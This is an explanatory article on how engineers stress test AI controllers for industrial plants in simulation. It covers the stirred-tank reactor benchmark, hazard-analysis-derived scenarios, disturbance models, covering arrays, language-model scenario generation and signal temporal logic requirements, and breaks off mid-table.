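# Stress testing and scenario simulation for industrial AI controllers before deployment

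## What is an AI controller in a factory, and how is it simulated?

An AI controller is software that includes a learned model and sets the commands or targets for a machine or industrial process. Before engineers put one in charge of a reactor, a kiln or a robot cell, they run it against a computer model of that equipment. Stress testing means adding faults, disturbances and unusual operating conditions to some of these runs to find out where the controller fails.

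Several plants already use such controllers. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Aramco and Yokogawa commissioned software agents that learned in a simulator and now control the unit that removes acid gases. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in steam and amine, the absorbing chemical. Yokogawa's learned control also runs a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company. A cement works at Muroran, in northern Japan, runs its kiln with a mixture of AI and older predictive methods, and CemNet's *Nippon Steel plant boosts efficiency with ABB automation* reports that automatic operation exceeded 90% in the initial phase. At Marl and Antwerp, models used by Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review them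 before making any adjustments. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that the company is working on transferring the recommendations to the control system automatically.

### The closed loop

Control engineers use the word plant for whatever they control, from a single tank to a row of robots. Sensors measure the plant's temperatures, flows or positions. The controller compares these measurements with the target and computes a command. Actuators such as valves and motors carry out the command, the plant responds, and the cycle repeats with new measurements. Outside disturbances, such as a colder feed, a worn pump or a heavier workpiece, also affect the plant.

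The loop is closed because every command alters the next measurement, which makes a controller harder to test than a program that only classifies. When an inspection camera misjudges one part, the next part is unaffected, but a controller that opens a valve too far then has to control a plant it has pushed off course, so its errors can cancel out or build on each other. A test therefore has to run over time. A scenario is the full description of a test, including the starting state, disturbances, faults and duration.

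### From PID to language models

Most factory control loops contain no learned model. They use PID controllers, which add three terms: one proportional to the current deviation from the target, one for the accumulated past deviations (the integral), and one for how fast the deviation is changing (the derivative). Engineers tune the weight of each term. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) reports that over 95% of process control loops use PID, and attributes this to the method's simple structure and its reliability over a wide range of conditions.

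Model predictive control, or MPC, spread through petroleum refineries in the 1970s. Bemporad, Ricker and Owen point out in *Model Predictive Control* that refineries often operate at the limits of their valves and other equipment. MPC can take such limits into account, but it needs an explicit model of the plant. At each step it predicts how the plant would respond to different sequences of commands over a short horizon, picks the best sequence that stays within the limits, applies the first command and repeats the calculation with new measurements.

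A learned controller skips that calculation. It is usually a neural network that maps measurements directly to commands, and reinforcement learning sets its internal weights. The network represents a policy, a rule that gives a command for every state of the plant. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost over a run. The cost might count distance from the target or energy use. Many authors instead speak of maximising a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed. The training algorithm tries commands, observes the results and their cost, and shifts the policy towards the commands that worked well. This takes a great many attempts, including bad ones, so training usually happens in a simulator.

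Learned controllers do not always outperform fixed rules. In *Balancing Specialization and Centralization*, Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers (2025) simulated a recycling plant that sorts material into five containers and presses it into bales. Their learned controllers earned negative reward until the researchers blocked invalid commands, such as starting a press that was already busy. A fixed rule that favoured the most abundant material and emptied the fullest container still earned more reward than any of the learned controllers.

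A language-model supervisor works above conventional controllers, setting targets or proposing actions for them to carry out. Learned controllers can also work at this level. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling in buildings, describes four roles for them. They can tune an existing PID loop, replace it, work together with MPC, or generate the targets and schedules that lower controllers follow. Industrial research also includes the tuning role. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026) uses a learning agent to find good parameters on a simulated industrial benchmark, then passes them to a simple PID controller. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) assigns the tuning to language-model agents. The controller's position matters for testing because a PID loop underneath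 can smooth out an abrupt command but will track a badly chosen target as closely as a good one.

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* is joint guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, and their partners. It places language models typically at the business levels of a company's computer hierarchy, and predictive machine learning closer to the physical process. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also note that developers usually build randomness into the outputs, so the same input can produce different responses. Testers can therefore conclude little from a single run of a scenario.

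### The safety layer

The safety layer sits beneath all these controllers and is separate from them. It consists of equipment that stops the plant or brings it to a safe state regardless of what the controller commands. Examples include an interlock that closes a feed valve at a temperature limit, emergency vents, and systems that quench or dump a reactor's contents. At Fadhili, Yokogawa connected its agents to the existing control system and left the safety and interlock functions unchanged.

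Some researchers add a software fallback, which supplements the safety layer but can't replace it. In *Mosaic* (2023), a monitor estimates the chance of a violation over the next few steps and hands control to a conventional controller when the estimate is too high. The monitor uses a simplified model that the researchers built from simulated runs, so errors in the simulator can carry over into its estimates.

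### What a simulator computes

A simulator takes the plant's place in the loop. At each time step it receives the controller's command and computes the plant's next state, which Bloor and colleagues write as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, dₜ)

Here x is the state (such as temperatures and concentrations), u is the command, and d is anything uncertain, such as a disturbance or an imprecisely known material property. The controller receives the new measurements and issues its next command, and the calculation repeats until the run ends. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) calls the record of a run a simulation trace. Engineers check the trace against the requirements, which state how the plant must behave over time in every run.

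Because d varies, the same command in the same state can have different results. In a toy example from Bloor and colleagues, a high coolant flow has a 90% chance of lowering the temperature and a 10% chance of leaving it unchanged because of a disturbance. A stress test consists largely of choosing the starting state and the sequence of d, while f and the controller stay fixed, so no choice of d can expose an error in f. Such errors are one source of the simulation gap, the difference between how a controller behaves in the simulator and in the real plant.

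Engineers can derive f from first principles, such as the conservation of mass and energy and the known speed of a reaction. This kind of physics model takes time and money to build, but its equations may still hold in conditions that the plant has never experienced. Engineers can also fit a model to plant data, which requires less theory, but its predictions become doubtful outside the range of the records, where engineers need them for stress tests. Many industrial models combine the two approaches. Evonik's "gray-box" models combine a description of thermodynamics and reaction speeds with a learned component, and draw on more than a million simulations that the company had already run.

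A digital twin is a simulator that engineers have fitted to one particular plant and keep up to date with its data. Liu and David use a stricter definition that requires the coupling to run both ways, so that the twin can also control its physical counterpart. This excludes models that are calibrated once and never updated, and ordinary control loops.

### The stirred-tank reactor

Research on testing AI controllers repeatedly uses a simulated chemical reactor from the software company MathWorks. MathWorks' *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of Exothermic Chemical Reactor* describes a perfectly mixed tank into which a reagent, A, flows at a constant rate. A turns into a product, B, in a reaction that gives off heat, and the mixture leaves the tank at the same rate. Coolant in a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. The reactor's state consists of two numbers, and three inputs affect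 it.

| Quantity | Role | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of A in the tank | state; the controlled quantity | 8.57 kmol/m³ |
| Temperature in the tank | state | 311.3 K |
| Temperature of the coolant | the controller's command | 298.15 K |
| Concentration of A in the feed | disturbance, measured | 10 kmol/m³ |
| Temperature of the feed | disturbance, measured | 298.15 K |

The controller has to bring the concentration of A down from 8.57 to 2 kmol/m³, so that far more of the reagent turns into product. It can only change the coolant temperature, and in MathWorks' version by no more than 5 degrees per half-second step. There is also a disturbance that it cannot measure directly, a sudden shift in the concentration at the exit. The final operating point is harder to hold than the initial one because the cooling no longer regulates itself there. If the tank gets slightly hotter,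 the reaction speeds up and releases more heat, which makes the tank hotter still, so the temperature tends to run away unless the controller keeps correcting it.

*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) includes the reactor in a public benchmark of nine simulated systems and requires the controlled quantity to stay within 0.5 of its target from time 25 to time 30. The researchers chose the 0.5 limit themselves. *Mosaic* uses the same reactor with a limit of 0.35 from time 27 to time 30.

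A run that breaks this requirement may only produce a tank of product outside its specification, but a more serious danger is thermal runaway. According to the European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), as the temperature rises, the cooling removes heat at a rate that grows linearly, while the reaction produces heat at a rate that grows exponentially, so beyond some point the cooling cannot keep up. The most common cause is failure of the cooling system, and another is a wrong mixture. In one accident in the bulletin, an operator at a resin plant loaded a vessel with 30 tonnes of a reactive ingredient instead of the 20 in the recipe. The vessel's safety valve was too small for the reaction, and the vessel burst, killing three people, injuring eleven and throwing heavy debris up to a kilometre away.

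That accident began with the feed, and two of the simulated reactor's disturbances also enter there. The simulator can show a controller losing control of the temperature, but it could not reproduce the rest of the accident. MathWorks models one reaction in a constant volume of liquid and leaves out both the further decomposition reactions that can follow overheating and the possibility that the vessel bursts.

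### Why ordinary runs are not enough

The most obvious reason to look for a controller's failures in simulation is that testing on a real plant can be dangerous, for example if it means loading a reactor with the wrong mixture. Cost is a close second, since a spoiled batch or a stopped line is expensive even when nobody is hurt. Simulation also makes it possible to test rare conditions. The combinations of conditions that defeat a controller may occur once in several years, so the plant's records hold few examples or none, but a simulator can produce them on demand and repeat them exactly.

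A good average over simulated runs can hide a rare, severe failure. Reinforcement learning optimises average performance, which one severe failure among thousands of smooth runs hardly changes. Bloor and colleagues note that the usual method of adding constraints to training also enforces them only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. Random trials can miss rare failures too. A controller that fails in one random run out of a thousand has about a 90% chance of completing a hundred runs without failing.

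Song and colleagues tested the conventional MPC controller that came with the reactor and found a small average error but a poor maximum error. In 100 runs with random inputs, it never broke the 0.5 requirement. They then applied four search algorithms, running each 30 times with up to 300 simulations per attempt. Every algorithm found a violation in at least 28 of its 30 attempts, after 36 to 57 simulations on average. The same searches found no violations by three learned controllers for the same reactor. Those three may have been sound, but Song and colleagues concluded from the whole benchmark that existing search methods are not effective enough on learned controllers. If so, the lack of violations is weak evidence that the three are safe.

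### Stress test, acceptance test and proof

In an acceptance test, engineers check that the controller passes each case on a list fixed in advance. MathWorks' demonstration resembles one of these cases. The target moves gradually to its new value, the two feed disturbances jump at 10 and 20 seconds, the exit concentration shifts at 40 seconds, and the controller handles all these changes. A pass is evidence about that case and very similar ones.

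Engineers run a stress test to find ways the controller can fail. They often use falsification, an automated search for a scenario in which the controller violates a requirement. One such scenario shows that the requirement does not hold in the simulator and gives the engineers a specific failure to fix. A search that finds no violation is harder to interpret, because the controller may still fail in a scenario that the search did not test.

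Formal proof covers every case of a model at once. In reachability analysis, for example, a program calculates a region that contains every state the plant and controller could reach from a given set of starting states, and checks that the region contains no forbidden state. Song and colleagues observe that such methods scale badly to large systems, so researchers usually demonstrate them on simple ones, and that falsification has much less of this problem. A proof also holds only for the f in the simulator, and a real reactor with a fouled cooling jacket may no longer match that f.

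## How are the edge conditions chosen?

Engineers cannot test every combination of starting values and disturbances at every time step, so they first narrow the choice by writing down the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the controller has to work. For the stirred-tank reactor, the envelope might cover a feed temperature of 288 to 308 K, a feed concentration of 9 to 11 kmol/m³ and a cooling jacket that has lost up to 20% of its ability to transfer heat. It should also state how fast these quantities may change, whether it includes start-up and shutdown, and which faults the controller has to tolerate.

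An edge condition lies at or near one of these limits, or combines conditions inside them that rarely occur together. Rare combinations are easy to overlook because a list of limits treats each quantity separately. For example, a feed that is at its hottest and richest at the same time breaks none of the limits above, but the reaction gives off the most heat in that state, and the plant may never have run in it.

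Engineers also run some scenarios slightly outside the envelope, where the controller no longer has to hold its target. A sensible requirement there is that it raises an alarm and hands over to a conventional controller before the safety layer has to act.

### From a description to a runnable test

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes three levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range and a distribution. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and only a concrete scenario can run in a simulator. The table shows one reactor scenario at all three levels, with illustrative figures.

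| Level | Reactor scenario |
|---|---|
| Functional | The feed becomes warmer and richer while the controller is lowering the concentration in the tank, and the tank thermometer reads low. |
| Logical | Feed temperature rises by 0–10 K and feed concentration by 0–1 kmol/m³, both at the same moment between 5 and 25 seconds. The thermometer reads 0–3 K low. |
| Concrete | The run starts at 8.57 kmol/m³ and 311.3 K. At 18 seconds the feed steps from 298.15 to 306.15 K and from 10 to 10.7 kmol/m³. The thermometer reads 2 K low throughout. The run ends at 30 seconds. |

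Each step down this table excludes some conditions. Whoever wrote the logical scenario decided that the two feed changes arrive together and that the thermometer never reads high. If the controller fails only when the concentration rises ten seconds after the temperature, engineers will not find the failure, however many concrete scenarios they run from these ranges.

Hodge and colleagues also distinguish edge cases, which are rare and lie at the boundaries of the envelope, from critical scenarios, which carry a safety risk. A scenario can be both, but a very unusual feed may be harmless, and an everyday feed may be dangerous. They draw on ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, which sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Engineers use stress testing mainly to find unsafe scenarios that nobody has thought of. When they find one, they can retrain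 the controller, add a safeguard or shrink the envelope.

### Hazard analysis as a source of scenarios

Process plants' hazard analyses already contain many functional scenarios. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant one section at a time. The team combines each variable, such as flow or temperature, with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and works out the possible causes and consequences of each deviation. In the resin-plant accident, where an operator overloaded a vessel, the deviation was "more" applied to the amount loaded.

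In failure mode analysis, the team lists the ways each sensor, pump and valve can fail and how each failure would affect the rest of the plant. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the controller's commands. The team considers four ways the controller could handle each command unsafely: not giving it when it is needed, giving it when it is harmful, giving it too early or too late, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The team then looks for the circumstances that would lead the controller to make each of these errors.

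| Method | One line of the analysis | Resulting scenario |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Coolant temperature, "more": the chiller loses capacity, the jacket removes less heat and the tank may run away. Safeguard: high-temperature interlock. | From 15 seconds on, the coolant is 5 K warmer than the command. |
| Failure mode analysis | Tank thermometer, frozen reading: the controller receives no sign of a temperature rise and cools too little. | The reading freezes at 12 seconds, while the concentration is falling. |
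| STPA | "Lower the coolant temperature", given too late: the concentration analyser is slow, so the command comes after the tank has begun to heat up. | Concentration readings arrive 2 seconds late throughout the run. |

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can identify unsafe scenarios in which every component is working to its specification. This makes it particularly useful for AI controllers, because a neural network can give a bad command when nothing has broken. It also suits a language-model supervisor, which might unsafely raise a production target based on an hour-old log.

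Teams often rank failure modes by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the three scores. This ranking needs care when used to choose edge conditions, because it can place a severe failure that almost never happens (9 × 1 × 7 = 63) below a common nuisance (4 × 5 × 4 = 80). Hodge and colleagues note that STPA can generate a very large number of scenarios, only a small portion of which are edge cases. All three methods also depend on what the team can imagine, so engineers add sampling and automated search.

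### A catalogue of disturbances

Engineers need a formula for each disturbance they simulate. In the table, y is the true value of a measured quantity, ŷ is the reading the controller receives, u is the command, v is the valve's actual position, and t₀ is the time the disturbance begins.

| Disturbance | Signal model | Values to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor bias | ŷₜ = yₜ + b | size b |
| Slow drift | ŷₜ = yₜ + r(t − t₀) | rate r, start t₀ |
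| Frozen reading | ŷₜ = y at time t₀, for all later t | start t₀ |
| Noise | ŷₜ = yₜ + eₜ, with eₜ random around zero | spread of e |
| Delay | ŷₜ = yₜ₋τ | delay τ |
| Sticking valve | vₜ = vₜ₋₁ while uₜ is within s of vₜ₋₁; otherwise vₜ = uₜ | stickiness s |
| Changed feedstock | dₜ = d₀ before t₀ and d₀ + Δ afterwards | step Δ, start t₀ |
| Worn equipment | k = k₀(1 − w), where k is a property such as heat transfer | wear w |

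The first five change only what the controller receives. If the thermometer reads 2 K low, a temperature controller can bring the reading exactly to its target and leave the tank 2 K too hot. A frozen reading is worse, because it looks like a steady plant. Noise is mostly a problem for controllers that react to the rate of change, such as a PID loop with a strong derivative term. With a delay, the controller corrects for a state the plant has already left, which is particularly dangerous at the reactor's final operating point, where a small temperature rise causes further heating.

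The last three act on the plant. A disturbance such as wear can use up the range within which a controller can adjust. The heat that the jacket removes is roughly k times the temperature difference between tank and coolant. If fouling reduces k by 20%, the difference has to grow by 25% to remove the same heat, since 1/0.8 = 1.25. The controller can manage this on an ordinary day, but may have no colder coolant available when a warm feed arrives.

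Some disturbances develop too slowly to show up in a short simulated run. A drift of 0.02 K per hour is unnoticeable over 30 seconds but adds up to more than 3 K in a week. Engineers therefore start the run with the accumulated error or wear already in place. Plants often run for months with a biased sensor or a fouled jacket, so a realistic stress test combines a sudden disturbance with one or two existing faults.

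Edge conditions for robot cells also need to cover play between gear teeth, friction in the joints, and the motors' maximum force, as well as disturbances from people nearby, such as a worker who reaches into the cell at the wrong moment.

### Tampered readings

Someone with access to the plant's network could falsify a reading deliberately. For a test, engineers can model this as a bounded perturbation:

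ŷₜ = yₜ + δₜ, with δₜ never larger than ε in either direction

The formula looks like the one for noise, but here an attacker chooses the values of δ. Noise is unrelated to the state of the plant and largely cancels out when readings are averaged. If each of 100 readings has an independent random error of up to 0.5 K, their average is typically wrong by only about 0.03 K. An attacker can keep the error at +0.5 K for all 100 readings, reverse it at the worst moment, or falsify several sensors so that they agree. Redundant sensors protect well against independent random faults, but much less well against someone who can alter all of them.

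The test designer chooses which readings the attacker can alter, for how long, and how large ε is. Without a bound, the test is pointless because no controller can work from readings that bear no relation to the plant. A natural choice for ε is the largest error that the plant's own plausibility checks would let through. Repeating the test with random noise of the same maximum size is also useful. If the controller withstands the noise but fails under the chosen errors, it is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, which a test with ordinary sensor faults would have missed. Falsification tools can search for the most harmful δ.

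### Choosing values from the ranges

A logical scenario with ten parameters still leaves engineers to pick the values. The simplest method is to set each parameter to its lowest and highest value in turn while keeping the others normal, which takes 20 runs plus one in which everything is normal. This finds single extreme values that the controller can't handle, but not combinations of them. Running every combination of lowest and highest values takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs and can still miss failures in the middle of a range. For example, a valve that sticks badly may trip an interlock immediately, while one that sticks moderately may cause an oscillation that lasts for hours.

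Random sampling includes the middle of the ranges and doesn't require engineers to know where the controller is weak. If they draw the values from the distributions seen in the plant, the share of runs that fail also gives a first estimate of how often failures would occur. However, random sampling can miss failures that depend on rare combinations of values. If a failure requires three parameters to all be in the top tenth of their ranges, and all combinations are equally likely, only one run in 1,000 will produce it on average.

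Space-filling designs spread the runs more evenly. In a Latin hypercube of 50 runs, engineers divide each parameter's range into 50 slices and use each slice exactly once, so no part of any single range goes untested. Combinations of three parameters don't benefit, because the expected number of runs with three given parameters all in their top tenths is still 50/1,000, or 0.05.

Replaying past incidents gives engineers edge conditions that nobody can call unrealistic. The scenario should include only the outside disturbances from the plant's records, such as a cold feed. The records also contain measurements that depended on what the old controller did, and the new controller would have given different commands and produced different measurements. Because incidents are few, it also helps to create variations of each one by making the disturbance larger, shifting its timing or adding a second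 fault.

### Covering combinations

Combinatorial testing guarantees that the tests include certain combinations of factors. Suppose engineers vary ten factors in the reactor simulation: feed temperature, feed concentration, starting temperature, starting concentration, thermometer bias, noise, measurement delay, valve stickiness, jacket fouling and the time at which the feed changes. With three levels each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At a minute per simulation, running them all would take 41 days.

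A covering array is a table with one row per run and one column per factor. In an array of strength 2, any two columns contain every possible pair of values at least once.

| Run | Feed temperature | Feed concentration | Jacket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | normal | clean |
| 2 | normal | rich | fouled |
| 3 | warm | normal | fouled |
| 4 | warm | rich | clean |

Four runs instead of eight cover every pair. The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 405 value pairs to cover. One run contains 45 of them. Nine runs would be enough if no value pair occurred twice, but such an arrangement exists for at most four factors with three levels. Ten factors take about 14 runs. NIST, the American standards institute, publishes tables of covering arrays, so engineers don't need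 to work out the array themselves. NIST also explains that the smallest possible size is generally unknown, so some published arrays may be larger than necessary.

Pairwise coverage can miss combinations of three conditions. In the small table, no run has a warm, rich feed and a fouled jacket together, although all three conditions push the reactor towards runaway. With ten factors at three levels each, any three factors have 27 combinations of values, so 14 runs leave at least 13 of them untried.

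Higher strengths close this gap but require more runs. In an example from SigmaZone, a software vendor, five factors at three levels need 11 runs to cover all pairs and 37 to cover all triples. Using fewer levels can offset this increase. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) shows an array that covers every triple of ten two-level factors in 13 runs. An engineer who mainly fears that several extremes will coincide could therefore drop the middle level and cover all triples in about as many runs as it takes to cover all pairs at three levels.

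In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker recommend testing combinations larger than pairs to detect elusive failures that occur only when several components interact. According to SigmaZone's page, most software failures come from interactions of two to six parameters. This pattern may not hold for a reactor whose heat builds up from many small causes.

Even a high-strength array only tests the levels in its columns. If the controller fails only at a valve stickiness between "medium" and "high", no row will reveal the failure. The order of events also goes untested unless engineers include it as a factor. One value can also mask the effects of others. If it trips the interlock after three seconds, the run ends when the other combinations in that row have barely been tested. Engineers should move such values into separate runs and cover the remaining combinations again.

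### Breaking the assumptions of the control design

All these methods treat the controller as a closed box. In *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023) instead choose tests that break its designers' assumptions. They list six such assumptions: separate control loops don't disturb each other, switching between modes does no harm, the physical model is accurate, the plant stays near its intended operating point, rounding errors don't matter, and calculating in discrete time steps doesn't matter either. Control theory can guarantee good behaviour while these assumptions hold, but only testing can show what happens when they fail.

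The researchers focus on the assumption about the operating point. Control engineers usually replace the plant's true equations with a linearised model, a straight-line approximation around one state. In the stirred-tank reactor, the reaction rate rises exponentially with temperature, so a straight line fits the curve well over a few degrees but badly over fifty. Linear models also leave out the limits of motors and valves, so a model that gives one unit of thrust for one volt gives a thousand units for a thousand volts.

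Each test is a sequence of targets for the control loop to follow:

r(t) = α · φ(γt)

Here φ is a repeating shape, such as a square or triangular wave, α sets its height, and γ sets its speed. Large or fast changes demand more from the motors and carry the plant further from its operating point. Mandrioli and colleagues measure the result by checking the output for frequencies that are not in the input. A linear loop can shrink or delay a sine wave but does not change its frequency, so new frequencies are a sign that the linear model no longer describes the loop.

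The procedure begins with sine waves. For each frequency, a program searches for the height at which the new frequencies become too strong, with the threshold set at 15% for these experiments. The program then generates square, ramp, trapezoidal and triangular waves below that height, since anything above it is too obviously outside the design to be interesting. It runs more tests near the top, where the loop starts to lose its guarantees.

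A simplified drone followed a target altitude that alternated between two levels 0.6 metres apart. When the levels were 1.5 metres apart, its motors reached their limit for a while, but it still followed the target. When they were 3.5 metres apart, it no longer reached the target and its path became a triangular wave.

Mandrioli and colleagues applied the method to seven simulated loops: altitude control of a small drone, altitude control of a light aircraft, and five versions of an electric motor that turns to a commanded angle. The motor resembles those in robot joints, and four of its versions had an added problem, such as friction or play between the gears. Across 30,187 tests, the actuators spent from 0 to 95% of the time at their limits.

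Larger and faster inputs did not always cause more trouble, contrary to the researchers' expectations. At high speeds the drone hardly responded to the target, so its motion stayed close to linear even though its motors were at their limits. Large, slow inputs pushed the electric motor's position sensor beyond its range, and the control algorithm then failed to bring it back for the rest of the run. Testing only the largest and fastest inputs would have missed this failure. In some tests the drone hit the ground. The main measure missed these crashes because they added no new frequencies, and the researchers found them only through a second check on how fast a change the loop could follow.

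All seven loops used conventional control, so the study provides no direct evidence about learned controllers. It is still relevant to language-model supervisors, because the tests vary the target, which is what a supervisor sends to the loops below it. A supervisor that changes the target every few seconds could push a well-tuned loop out of its design range, even if each target was reasonable on its own. A learned controller has no linearised model to test, but its training also rests on assumptions, such as a range of feed temperatures or a fixed interval between readings. Those assumptions are an obvious basis for tests.

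### Scenarios written by language models

Writing functional scenarios and turning them into numbers takes a lot of human work. In October 2026, Hodge and colleagues at the University of York reported a system that uses language models to do both. It runs entirely on one laptop, so a company's safety data never leaves the machine.

A model from the Qwen family receives a description of the environment, the robot, the requirements and the task. It writes four scenarios at a time as structured text with exact coordinates. A second model, from the Nemotron family, criticises each scenario, and Qwen revises it. The critic is a different model because Qwen tended to confirm its own work when it reviewed itself. Ordinary software then checks the format, and the simulator runs the scenario 50 times. Qwen's next instruction follows a fixed rule. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, collided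 more than 24 times, or visited under three quarters of its targets on average, Qwen writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it has to write something unlike the recent ones.

The controller under test was a neural network that steers a simulated robot around a circular room. The robot has to visit up to 20 numbered tiles along the wall in ascending order and avoid the obstacles on the floor. It senses its surroundings with seven laser beams, none of which points backwards. The network was trained with five movable obstacles of size 1. The test scenarios could have up to ten obstacles of sizes up to 3, so many of them were harder than any of the training scenarios.

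Hodge and colleagues compared the language models with two random generators, one placing 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each method produced 512 scenarios, and the robot ran each scenario 50 times, for 25,600 runs per method. The robot completed roughly 80% of its runs with both random generators, but it completed fewer and collided more often with the language models' scenarios. The worst scenario had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point. In its 50 runs, the robot collided 89 times, ran out of time in 15 and went to a wrong tile in 7. An earlier version of the same layout caused 144 collisions but only 2 timeouts.

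The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from the way the obstacles and tiles were arranged. The language models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum of each, and a room with more obstacles and more stops is harder in any arrangement. A random generator fixed at the same numbers would have been a fairer comparison. The models also left parts of the space untested. They tended to place obstacles along the eight compass directions and in regular patterns such as arcs and diamonds, whereas the random scenarios were spread more evenly and included a few very bad cases by chance. Hodge and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

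The models' own descriptions are also an unreliable guide to which scenarios are hard. A model described one scenario as placing obstacles "in strategic positions to block the most direct routes", but the robot completed all 50 runs of it without a collision. When the models tried to vary a difficult scenario, they sometimes made it easy. A factory could adapt the method to a reactor by replacing coordinates with feed temperatures and fault times, but the York study tested only this one robot task, with stationary obstacles.

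### Impossible or only surprising?

Automatic generators produce some scenarios that could never happen. In the York study, some layouts had more than the ten obstacles the instructions allowed. When the researchers left out the description of the robot, Qwen put obstacles on the robot's starting point. Random sampling and covering arrays can also combine incompatible conditions, such as a thermometer that is frozen and drifting at once.

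Failures in physically impossible scenarios waste engineers' time, but an overly strict filter is worse because it removes the surprising scenarios the tests were meant to find. The safest rule is to reject a scenario only when someone can name the physical law or limit it breaks. For example, a valve can't be 120% open, and a tank can't receive more reagent than the pipe can carry. The fact that nobody has seen a scenario before is not enough reason to reject it. A filter that compared each scenario with past batches would have rejected 30 tonnes of an ingredient in a 20-tonne recipe.

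Software can apply most hard limits before a run. Hodge and colleagues suggest that when a layout has too many obstacles, a program could request a new layout or delete some obstacles at random. Deleting obstacles keeps part of the original layout, though it may remove the one that made the layout difficult. With covering arrays, engineers should give the forbidden combinations to the program that builds the array, because deleting a forbidden row afterwards would also delete the valid pairs it contained. The manual for the statistics software JMP refers to methods for excluding these combinations.

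Some possible scenarios leave the controller no chance of success. In the York room, obstacles can box the robot in so completely that no steering policy could reach the next tile. Engineers can look for such cases by giving the same scenario to a different controller, ideally one that knows the disturbances in advance. If that controller fails too, the scenario is a poor test of skill at the normal task, but it can still test another requirement, such as that a boxed-in robot should stop and call for help. The York robot instead kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle out of the way, which would be a serious failure if the obstacle were a person.

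Other scenarios could occur in the plant, but the simulator can't model them accurately. For example, a model that assumes a constant volume of liquid gives meaningless numbers once the reactor's contents would start to boil. Engineers should mark such a run as unresolved, rather than as a pass or a failure, and look for another way to test the scenario. They should also keep a record of every rejected scenario and the reason for rejecting it, and have someone who did not write the filter review a sample from time to time.

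## How does an automated search find a failing scenario?

An automated search may run thousands of scenarios overnight, too many for a person to review, so the program needs an exact rule for judging whether the controller coped. "Keep the concentration near its target" is too vague because it doesn't specify how near, from what time, or whether a brief excursion counts. Falsification tools therefore take each requirement as a formula and use the simulation trace to calculate the margin by which the run satisfied or broke it.

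### Requirements as formulas

Most of these tools use signal temporal logic, or STL, a notation for statements about quantities that vary over time. An STL formula starts from a comparison at a single moment, such as e ≤ 0.5, where e is the distance between the concentration in the tank and its target. Operators then extend the comparison over a time interval. "Always", written □, requires it to hold at every moment of the interval. "Eventually", written ◇, requires it to hold at one moment or more. In this notation, the reactor requirement of Song and colleagues becomes

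□[25, 30] (e ≤ 0.5)

The robustness score replaces the plain pass or fail with a number. A few rules are enough to calculate it for any formula.

| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| e ≤ 0.5 at one moment | 0.5 − e |
| always A | the lowest score of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the highest score of A in the interval |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| A or B | the higher of the two scores |
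| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |

If the error peaks at 0.38 between times 25 and 30, the run scores 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.12. If it peaks at 0.62, the run scores −0.12 and has violated the requirement. Because the requirement uses "always", only the worst moment counts, so a single spike to 0.62 scores the same as five time units spent at 0.62. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes the score as the radius of a tube around the run's curve. Any other curve that stays inside the tube also satisfies the requirement.

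The rule for "and" works poorly when the quantities have different units. Suppose engineers also require the tank to stay below 390 K, and a run comes within 0.12 kmol/m³ of the first limit and within 5 K of the second. The combined score is the smaller number, 0.12. A scenario that heats the tank by another 4 K still scores 0.12, so the score gives the search no indication that the tank is now within 1 K of its temperature limit. Dividing each margin by a typical range for that quantity reduces the problem.

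### Five kinds of requirement

Song and colleagues sort the requirements in their benchmark into five kinds. The reactor has requirements of only the first three kinds, so the examples of the other two come from a car engine's fuel controller and a cruise control.

| Kind | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | always A | The reactor's error stays within 0.5 from time 25 to 30. |
| Soft safety | always A, with violations allowed but measured | The reactor's error is zero from time 25 to 30; the researchers record its average and its maximum. |
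| Steady state | eventually (always A) | At some point the reactor's error falls to 0.4 or less and stays there for 4 time units. |
| Resilience | always (if A, then eventually B) | Whenever the air-to-fuel ratio is more than 10% off, it returns within 1 time unit. |
| Liveness | eventually A | The car reaches a speed of at least 1 at some point. |

A controller can pass one of these and fail another because each formula measures a different feature of the same curve. The next table gives scores for three invented reactor runs, with the error sampled once per time unit.

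| Run | Error at times 25 to 30 | Hard safety | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles slowly | 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
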